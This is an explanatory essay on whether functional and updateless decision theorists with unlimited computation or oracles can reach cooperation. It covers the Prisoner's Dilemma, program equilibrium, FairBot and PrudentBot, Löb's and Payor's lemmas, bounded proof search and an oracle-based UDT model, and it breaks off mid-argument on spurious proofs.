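# Can functional and updateless decision theorists with unlimited computation reach cooperation? Oracles, agent designs and unsolved problems

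## Choices as outputs of algorithms, and what unlimited computation adds

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are closely related theories of rational choice that treat a decision as the output of an algorithm. The same algorithm may run in several places, and other agents may predict its output, so a follower of either theory asks what would happen if the algorithm gave one output rather than another in all of those places at once. The theories grew out of puzzles about copies and predictors. In many of these puzzles, their followers cooperate and do better than followers of their main rival, causal decision theory, who do not cooperate.

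Cooperation with an exact copy is the easy case. It is much less clear whether two agents of this kind would cooperate if their programs differed, and neither theory includes a complete procedure that one could run to find out. One way to make progress is to ignore limits on computing power and assume that the agents can carry out any computation, however long, or can even consult an "oracle", a mathematical device that correctly answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Whether they then reach cooperative outcomes depends on how the agents are designed and which oracle they have.

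### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a common view that the game illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality.

Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, then player 1 gets 2q − p on average and player 2 gets 2p − q. These payoffs fit the worked examples in *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, a post from a series on agents with oracles.

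| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Player 1's payoff, 2q − p, falls as p rises, whatever q is, so player 1 does best with p = 0. Player 2 does best with q = 0 for the same reason. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which pays each player 0, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, which pays each 1.

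An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, and neither is any other outcome in which both players cooperate with probability below 1, because raising p and q by the same small amount benefits both. The Pareto optimal outcomes are exactly those in which at least one player cooperates for certain. They include mutual cooperation, but also outcomes in which one player exploits the other. For example, if player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 loses 1. In general, player 1's payoff minus player 2's is 3(q − p), so the player who cooperates with higher probability does worse.

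### The twin case under three decision theories

Suppose that the other player is a psychological twin, who reasons in the same way from the same considerations but sits in a separate room. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this case to introduce FDT and compare it with the two standard theories. Under each theory, the agent should imagine taking each action and pick the one with the best expected result. The theories differ over what she should hold fixed while imagining each action.

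An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers what her physical act would cause. Her act can't affect her twin in the other room, so she treats q as fixed. Cooperating then gives her 2q − 1 and defecting gives her 2q. She defects, her twin defects by the same reasoning, and each gets 0.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) instead asks what her act would be evidence for. Let r be the probability that the twin cooperates given that she cooperates, and s the probability that it cooperates given that she defects. Cooperating has expected value 2r − 1 and defecting has expected value 2s, so she cooperates whenever r − s exceeds one half. With a perfect twin, r is 1 and s is 0, so she cooperates.

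An FDT agent thinks of herself as computing a mathematical function, and asks which output of that function would be best. Her twin computes the same function, so when she imagines the output "cooperate", she imagines both of them cooperating, for a payoff of 1. When she imagines "defect", both defect, for a payoff of 0. She holds fixed everything that does not depend on the function's output. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that she controls the output of her own algorithm, and therefore also her twin's, because they are the same algorithm.

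EDT and FDT agree about twins but disagree when a choice is merely correlated with an outcome. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The standard EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though more elaborate versions of EDT avoid this conclusion. The FDT agent smokes. The lesion doesn't compute or model her decision function, so she treats her chance of cancer as the same whether or not she smokes.

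Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that matters to FDT *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both depend on the sum 6288 + 1048. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent likewise depends on the agent's decision function. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a transparent box containing $1,000. The FDT agent treats the prediction as varying with the output of its decision function, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and taking both boxes $11,000. The CDT agent treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed and takes both boxes.

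Formally, write V for utility, x for the agent's observations, P for her beliefs and G for a graph of what depends on what. In each theory the agent chooses the action a that maximizes an expected value:

- EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph and leaves the rest unchanged. The CDT agent applies it to her bodily act, while the FDT agent applies it to the output of her own decision function, which is a variable in her model. The FDT agent's observations, x, only determine which output she intervenes on, and she does not condition on them.

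An older, shorter argument leads to the same conclusion about twins. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter described *superrational* players, who assume that all superrational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer. In a symmetric game, this sets p = q before anyone starts maximizing, so each player's payoff becomes 2p − p = p, which is highest at p = 1. The assumption does not hold against an ordinary best-responder, so a superrational player defects against one. Hofstadter's argument relies on symmetry, and theorists have not agreed on how to extend it to games in which the players' positions differ.

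### From choosing actions to choosing policies

UDT predates the published version of FDT. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai posted the original proposal on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, before the theory was called UDT. In that post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an algorithm S, which receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and returns an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S on X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that call another subroutine S′ if S′ always returns the same output as S. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains S.

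The agent has a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output, a "mathematical intuition" assigns probabilities to the ways the programs might run if S gave that output, and the agent picks the output with the highest expected utility. Dai did not explain how the mathematical intuition works, and listed uncertainty about mathematical facts as an open problem.

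This agent is updateless in that it never discards a possibility because of what it has observed. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov had posed earlier that year. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. For an agent that updates on this fact, paying only loses $100. Dai's agent pays because it still gives weight to both outcomes of the toss. If it starts with $100 and Omega predicts perfectly, a disposition to pay leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a disposition to refuse leaves it with $100 either way.

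In February 2010 Dai found that the original agent can go wrong when copies of it receive different inputs, because each copy waits for its input and then chooses an output for that input alone. Suppose Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to pick A or B. They get $10 each if their picks differ and nothing if they match.

Copy 1 has to work out what picking A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it concludes that copy 2 would also pick A, then by symmetry picking B would mean that copy 2 picks B, and every option looks worthless. If it concludes that copy 2 would pick the opposite letter, then A and B look equally good, and it may as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and picks A too, so they match and get nothing.

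The revised agent sets its input aside and first chooses a *policy*, a complete rule saying what to do after each possible input. There are four: always A, always B, A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, or the reverse. The last two earn $10 each. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, settle on the same policy and then look up their own entries in it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives exact statements of both versions. The original, UDT1, maximizes over outputs Y for a given input X:

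EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Here E ranges over the possible joint execution histories of the programs, U is utility and M is the mathematical intuition's probability for E. The revised version, UDT1.1, maximizes over policies f, before looking at any input:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

It then returns whatever the best policy assigns to the input it actually received.

UDT1 would succeed in this example if its mathematical intuition led copy 1 to expect $10 only from A and copy 2 to expect $10 only from B, but that would build in the plan the copies were supposed to find. Later work has mostly followed the revision. LessWrong's page on updateless decision theory defines the optimal agent as the one whose policy is best according to its prior beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies, though they present the simpler version.

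The revision relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. Dai was pessimistic about agents that differ in either, and suspected that considering logical correlations might never be enough on its own for them to reach an outcome that is good and fair for everyone.

### When do two processes compute the same function?

The argument so far has relied heavily on the idea of "the same function", but nobody has given a general definition of when two physical processes compute the same function. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) illustrates the problem with two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign land and is identical, except that it shows a minus sign exactly where the first shows none, and none where the first shows one. If people in the foreign land read the minus sign as we read its absence, it is natural to say that the two calculators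 run the same algorithm. If they read it as we do, the second calculator gives wrong answers, even though nothing inside either machine is different.

A related problem is how finely to individuate algorithms. Bubble sort and merge sort both sort a list, but by different steps. If an FDT agent counts processes as the same whenever their inputs and outputs match, she shares an algorithm with agents whose reasoning looks nothing like hers. If she also requires the same steps, small differences will leave her sharing an algorithm with almost no one. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which discusses the two sorting methods for other purposes, reports continuing disagreement about what makes two physical processes implement the same method. Some philosophers, including David Chalmers, think a causal or mechanistic account can settle it. Even if they are right, near-copies would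 still be a problem. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* finds nothing in FDT that could determine whether changing my algorithm would also change that of my brother, or of an almost exact copy of me.

Even perfect copies face a separate difficulty. If a function outputs "cooperate" on some input, that output is mathematically necessary. To evaluate defection, the FDT agent must consider what would happen if the function had output something else, which is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call such conditionals *counterpossibles*. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, counts the lack of a theory of counterpossibles among FDT's main challenges and notes that FDT's proponents admit the gap. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares give no method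 for finding the relevant probabilities, and suggests that an agent might instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given action.

Yudkowsky and Soares's equation for FDT takes the dependency graph G as an input, and they call working out such a graph from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the field. They also consider having the agent ask "what if I used a different function?" instead of "what if my function had a different output?" This fails because the predictor is still predicting the function the agent actually uses, so she would have to imagine that prediction changing too. They argue that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from conjectures that may well be false, so they think workable heuristics must exist. That is some reason for optimism, but heuristics would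 still leave these dependencies undefined, and without a definition FDT's advice can be unclear even in Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests that FDT may recommend taking both boxes if the predictor sorts people into categories instead of modelling their decision functions.

### Games between programs

The objection is weaker if the agents are explicit programs. Two programs compute the same function when they return the same output on every input. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, but the definition is unambiguous.

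This is one attraction of *program games*, in which each player submits a program that can read, or ask questions about, the other players' programs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004 for a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one. The rules place few limits on what a program may do with its opponent's code. Caspar Oesterheld explains on AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that a program could check whether the code looks cooperative, or apply a pointless test such as cooperating only if the fifth character is an "a".

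One possible program cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 0 instead of 1, so submitting this program is a program equilibrium for both players. The equilibrium is fragile, because one extra space in either program makes both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) sought programs that can cooperate without identical code and never cooperate with a defector.

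Requiring equilibrium also rules out very few outcomes. A general theorem about program games implies that any feasible pair of payoffs can arise in some program equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least what the other cannot prevent them from getting, which is 0 in this game. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, but so do mutual defection and an outcome in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates half the time, giving player 1 a payoff of 1.5 and player 2 a payoff of 0.

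Dependence is also easier to handle among programs. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) stipulates it with a function F that takes the agent's policy and returns the policy of each process that depends on it. If F is the identity, the other process is in effect a copy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent maximizes 2F(p) − p, where p is her probability of cooperating. She defects if F is constant and cooperates if F(p) = p. More generally, if F is a straight line, she cooperates when its slope exceeds one half. For programs that can consult an oracle, Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles: Introduction*, instead defines dependence by what the code asks. One algorithm depends on another if it asks the oracle about the other's output, directly or through a chain of such questions. Garrabrant calls this notion clunky and regards finding a better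 one as a hard problem. The definition would miss the connection between two programs that compute the same function without either asking about the other.

So program games answer part of the objection. They define exactly what an agent is and when two agents are copies, and they offer workable substitutes for dependence. But they do not give a general account of what would follow if a program had an output other than its actual one.

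### Why more computation is not enough

Two agents that are programs cannot both decide by fully simulating each other, however much computing power they have. Suppose program A decides by fully simulating B playing against A, and B decides by fully simulating A playing against B. A cannot finish until its simulated B finishes, the simulated B cannot finish until its own simulated A finishes, and so on without end, so neither program ever returns an answer.

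A program can avoid the regress by cooperating outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the opponent's program playing against it and copying the opponent's simulated move. Two such programs stop with probability 1, after 1/ε levels of simulation on average, and always cooperate. A player who deviates by defecting with probability d saves d units but loses 2(1 − ε)d, because the other program copies each defection with probability 1 − ε. The deviation therefore leaves the player worse off as long as ε is below one half. Simulation succeeds here, but only through a special design, which gives no general method for finding out what an arbitrary opponent will do.

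No program provides such a method. Suppose a program Predict always halts and correctly reports whether any given program will cooperate. Now write another program, Contrary, that runs Predict on Contrary's own source code, then defects if Predict reports cooperation and cooperates if Predict reports defection. (Programs can obtain their own source code by a standard trick.) Predict is wrong either way, so no such program exists. This *diagonal argument* doesn't depend on limits on time or memory, so it still holds with unlimited computation in the ordinary sense.

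To go further, theorists add an oracle. In computability theory, this is a black box that a program can consult while it runs and that correctly answers any question of a specified kind in a single step. Theorists assume the answers are available so they can study what programs could do with them, without supposing that an oracle could be built. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which determines whether any given ordinary program eventually stops. A program that searches through all possible proofs of a statement stops if and only if a proof exists, so the oracle can determine whether the statement has a proof of any length. It can also determine whether two programs that always halt compute the same function, by checking whether a search for an input on which they differ would ever stop.

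A halting oracle lets an agent predict any ordinary program, including one that never finishes. But two agents that both have the oracle cannot use it to predict each other, because a program that consults the oracle is not an ordinary program. If the oracle's answers covered such programs, one could write a new version of Contrary that asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite. There are two main ways around this. Agents can restrict themselves to searching for proofs about each other, where Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability, supports cooperation. Or they can use a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle and avoids contradiction by randomizing some of its answers.

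Accurate mutual prediction does not always determine the outcome. Garrabrant considers two players who each match the other's probability of cooperating. Any oracle report that gives both players the same probability p will come true, including certain cooperation (p = 1) and certain defection (p = 0). Each of these outcomes is a *fixed point*, a set of strategies that remains unchanged when every player responds to an accurate prediction of the others. Each player's payoff is p, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and their code does not determine which. Two best-responders, by contrast, have mutual defection as their only fixed point, so they defect whichever oracle they use.

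By 2018, researchers working on these oracles had therefore split the task of formalizing FDT for agents with unlimited computation into two problems. One is to find the algorithm the agent should run, which determines which fixed points exist. The other is to find an oracle that selects a Pareto optimal one of them.

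## Agents that cooperate when they can prove the other will

CliqueBot, from the previous section, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects even against a CliqueBot written in another programming language. Its designers could add a list of other acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues point out that this leaves all the reasoning to the designers. The program still can't determine whether an unfamiliar opponent would cooperate.

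To cooperate with more opponents, a program has to respond to what they do instead of how their code looks. Simulating an opponent can lead to an infinite regress, so Barasz and colleagues designed agents that look for mathematical proofs about what the opponent will do.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a proof, of any length, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program does and about what PA itself can prove.

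FairBot's move is easy to work out against some opponents. CooperateBot always cooperates, and a short proof shows this, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot always defects, so as long as PA proves only truths, it contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot defects.

FairBot's behaviour against another FairBot is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so cooperation may seem circular. Mutual defection looks consistent, because if both defect there is no proof to find, but mutual cooperation looks consistent too. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version of this match, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

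In fact the two FairBots cooperate. The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the sentence of arithmetic stating that a PA proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means that if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only for those φ that it also proves. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ means that PA is consistent. The theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that PA can't prove its own consistency unless PA is inconsistent.

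The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent to □S → φ. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and reason inside PA:

- If S has a proof, then PA can also prove that S has a proof. Since S is equivalent to □S → φ, combining the two gives a proof of φ. So □S → □φ.
- By the assumption, □φ → φ, so □S → φ.
- But that is just S. So PA has now proved S, and it can prove that it has done so, which gives □S.
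- From □S and □S → φ, it follows that φ.

Now consider two FairBots, which may have different source code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The proof has five lines:

1. ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A. This is the definition of FairBot: each one cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
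3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each.
4. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. ⊢ A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4, with A ∧ B as φ.

So PA proves that both cooperate, both searches find the proofs they need, and both FairBots cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on how either program's code is written. The FairBots can even use different axioms, as long as both of their systems can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument.

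It matters that FairBot needs a proof to cooperate rather than to defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also studies CUPOD, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with unlimited proof searches defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the five lines gives the proof.

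### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, FairBot therefore never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

This makes a pair of FairBots a program equilibrium. A player who submits some other program can get FairBot to cooperate only if that program also cooperates, and then the payoff is 1, the same as from submitting FairBot. If the program defects, so does FairBot, and the payoff is 0.

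FairBot's proof system must be sound, or FairBot may cooperate with an agent that defects. For example, a FairBot might use PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and face an opponent that cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. PA is consistent, so the opponent defects. But this FairBot can prove from its false axiom that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and loses 1.

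### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 1, although it could defect and get 2. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and compare CooperateBot to a cold virus. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect friends, and the virus "could" mutate into something much worse but almost certainly won't. One can describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. If the person cared about the virus's welfare, their payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

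Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent only if both of the following hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The second condition rules out opponents that always cooperate. The table shows how the four agents play, with the row agent's move first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

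| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D |
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |

Take the match between PrudentBot and FairBot. Let P be the sentence "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and F the sentence "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

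PrudentBot's second condition requires PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that FairBot finds no such proof and defects. The second condition therefore holds.

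PA can't complete this argument alone, because it can't prove its own consistency. But PA can prove that the finite proof just described is valid in PA+1. PA therefore proves that the second condition holds, and so that P is equivalent to the first condition, □F. By FairBot's definition, F is equivalent to □P. These two equivalences give line 1 of the proof for two FairBots, with F and P in place of A and B. The other four lines follow as before, so both agents cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, since PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

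PrudentBot needs a test like the one involving DefectBot to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues study *modal agents*, whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler agents. Suppose such an agent considers only the opponent's move against itself. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both.

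No program, including PrudentBot, is the best agent against every opponent, because an opponent can always single out some agent for punishment. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that PA can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 1 from it and PrudentBot gets 0. Barasz and colleagues also describe a sequence of FairBot variants whose cooperation can be proved only by assuming that stronger and stronger systems are consistent. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, including FairBot and PrudentBot, fails to reach mutual cooperation with variants far enough along the sequence.

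### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to the same kind of cooperation. His lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, interprets x as "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, that is, if it will cooperate provided that it can verify that it will. The lemma then states that if the group provably cooperates whenever it can verify its own trustworthiness, it cooperates. The proof has six lines:

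1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not □x is.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). By line 1, one can extend any proof of x to a proof of □x → x.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x). Line 4 has a proof, and PA can verify that it does.
6. ⊢ x. This follows from lines 5 and 3.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses the lemma to prove cooperation among three agents, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. The argument doesn't need the special sentence S from the proof of Löb's theorem. It takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for a proof that begins by proving Löb's theorem.

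When □ means provability, Payor's lemma doesn't lead to a new kind of agent, because, as *Is there only one FairBot?* points out, Payor's condition for cooperating is equivalent to FairBot's. The lemma is attractive mainly because it might also work for agents that are confident about each other but can't prove what the other will do.

Suppose □φ instead means that an agent gives φ a probability above some threshold, say 0.9. The proof of Löb's theorem requires the agent to believe b whenever it believes both a and a → b. But if a and a → b each have probability just above 0.9, the probability of b may be only a little over 0.8, which is below the threshold. Payor's proof takes this step only when a → b has been proved, which makes b at least as probable as a. So the same six-line proof works if the agent's probabilities follow two rules and the system can prove that they do. The first rule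 is that anything provable has probability 1. The second is that if a provably implies b, then b is at least as probable as a.

An agent could satisfy these rules trivially by giving every sentence probability 1, so the lemma is useful only if the rules also hold in a sensible theory of probability. That theory must cover sentences about the agent's own probabilities, which easily lead to paradox. There is an argument that both rules hold in a logic Paul Christiano proposed in 2012, although no program can compute the probabilities in that logic. The reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version of the lemma as a possibility. This version is promising but conditional, and is separate from later designs in which FairBot-like agents respond directly to the probability that the other player cooperates.

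### What the halting oracle contributes

If FairBot were an ordinary program, it would never defect, because its search would run forever when no proof exists. With a halting oracle, FairBot can check whether the search would ever stop, and defect if it would not. PrudentBot needs two such checks, one for proofs in PA and one for proofs in PA+1.

The opponent may use the oracle too. This doesn't lead to the usual contradiction, because the agents ask the oracle only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs even when they look for statements about an agent with an oracle. Proof-based agents avoid the contradiction by failing to predict some opponents, such as a version of the program Contrary that defects if PA proves that it will cooperate, and cooperates otherwise. If PA is sound, it contains no such proof, since the program would then defect and the proof would be wrong. So the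 program cooperates, and PA can't prove this. The oracle correctly answers that no proof exists, but this answer doesn't predict what the program will do.

Matches between modal agents don't strictly require the oracle. Barasz and colleagues show that an algorithm can work out the result of any such match in finite time from the agents' logical definitions, and two of the researchers wrote a program that checked the results.

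### Cooperation with bounded proofs

A more practical version of FairBot, FairBot_k, would search only for proofs of up to k characters and defect if it found none. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, so it doesn't show that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. The notation □_n φ means "φ has a proof of at most n characters".

Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows sufficiently fast. In an efficient proof system, it only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly how many symbols it takes to write k down. The theorem is:

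If ⊢ □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a threshold above which ⊢ p(k) for every k.

To apply it, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. By definition, FairBot_k cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k) at most k characters long, so the condition holds. Two copies therefore cooperate once k is large enough.

Critch extended this to agents with different code. Each agent must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and its search limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such agents cooperate without needing an oracle once their own limits are large enough.

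In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalized bounded agents like these in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Their DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot_k under another name, and their CupodBot is CUPOD with the same limit. They confirmed that DupocBot cooperates with itself when k is large. They also showed that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k, which settled a problem Critch, Dennis and Russell had listed as open.

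The proof uses a symmetry between the two actions. In the programs' proof system, one action stands for 0 and the other for 1, but no axiom specifies which is which, so swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. If the actions are also swapped in the code of both programs, each program's search succeeds or fails as before, and both moves are reversed. But this swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the match is the same except that the players have traded places. CupodBot's move must therefore be the opposite of DupocBot's. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. With the payoffs used here, it gets 2 and CupodBot loses 1.

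Players may not choose DupocBot even when it is available. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria when both players choose, possibly at random, from eight programs. In some equilibria both players always cooperate, in others both always defect, and in one they both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot at least one time in nine.

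A bounded PrudentBot is harder to build. Barasz and colleagues expected that, with suitable limits, all their theorems would carry over to bounded agents, but Critch and colleagues considered it unclear whether existing results were enough to produce bounded versions of all modal agents. One difficulty is proving that a search has failed. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound system can't contain such a proof, so the program defects, but any proof that it defects is longer than k characters. PrudentBot's second condition also requires proof that a search fails, in this case an opponent's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates. With proofs of unlimited length, PrudentBot can prove this by moving from PA to PA+1, but a bounded agent can only increase its limit.

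This leaves some matches unresolved. One program in the formalization cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if the search fails, as it always does against DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove this failure within its own k characters. Duclaux and colleagues trace the question to an open problem in logic, the length of the shortest proof that no contradiction has a proof of at most n characters. Logicians have shown that this length grows at least as fast as some positive power of n, but they don't know whether about n characters are enough.

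Even for two copies of FairBot_k, nobody knows how large k has to be. Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses this as an open problem for mathematicians, asking how long the shortest proof of φ can be when □φ → φ has a proof n symbols long. He asks for a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants in one standard system, and for a specific value of k above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. As a first step, he suggests choosing two simple agents and a weak proof system, and finding by computer the smallest limit at which they cooperate. If the required proofs were astronomically long, the bounded agents would be little more practical than the ones with oracles.

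### Agents designed for one game

FairBot and PrudentBot solve the Prisoner's Dilemma because their designers decided in advance which action to aim for. Neither program refers to payoffs. If mutual cooperation gave each player −5 instead of 1, two FairBots would still cooperate, because the proof that they cooperate would be the same.

In other games it may not be clear what "cooperate" should mean. Barasz and colleagues note that analogues of their agents turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, where they still have to settle on one of several acceptable outcomes. For example, three agents might have to divide a prize that they will lose unless a majority agrees on how to split it. They can't work out which split to choose just by reading each other's code. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently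 intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

No one derived these agents from FDT or UDT. A follower of either theory compares the results of its possible outputs and chooses the output with the best result, whereas FairBot never considers what would happen if it cooperated or defected. To apply either theory with proofs, an agent would need to know its payoffs and search for proofs about the consequences of its own actions.

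## An updateless agent that proves what follows from its own choice

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes an agent that proves what follows from its own choice. The design builds on an idea he had developed with Vladimir Nesov. The agent and the world are both programs, and the agent has the source code of both. The agent's output is A, and the world program computes a utility U. The world program can run the agent as a subroutine, once or several times, so the agent would start an infinite regress if it ran the world program. It looks instead for proofs of statements of the form "if A = a, then U = u".

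Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, because a proof about what follows from A = a has to account for every place where the world runs the agent's code or another program that provably gives the same output.

### Spurious proofs

An agent can go badly wrong if it follows the obvious procedure of finding a utility that each action provably leads to, then taking the action with the highest one. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if PA can prove that the agent doesn't take some action, it can also prove that the action leads to any utility at all.

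For example, suppose an agent can take $10 or $5 and gets the amount it takes. For each action, it uses a halting oracle to check whether PA proves that the action leads to $0, then $5, then $10, and it stops at the first amount with a proof. It then takes the action with the higher proven amount, or the $5 if there is a tie. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves φ. The agent checks $0 first, so it values taking the $10 at $0. It values taking the $5 at no less than that, so it takes the $5.
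2. Since the agent doesn't take the $10, φ is true.
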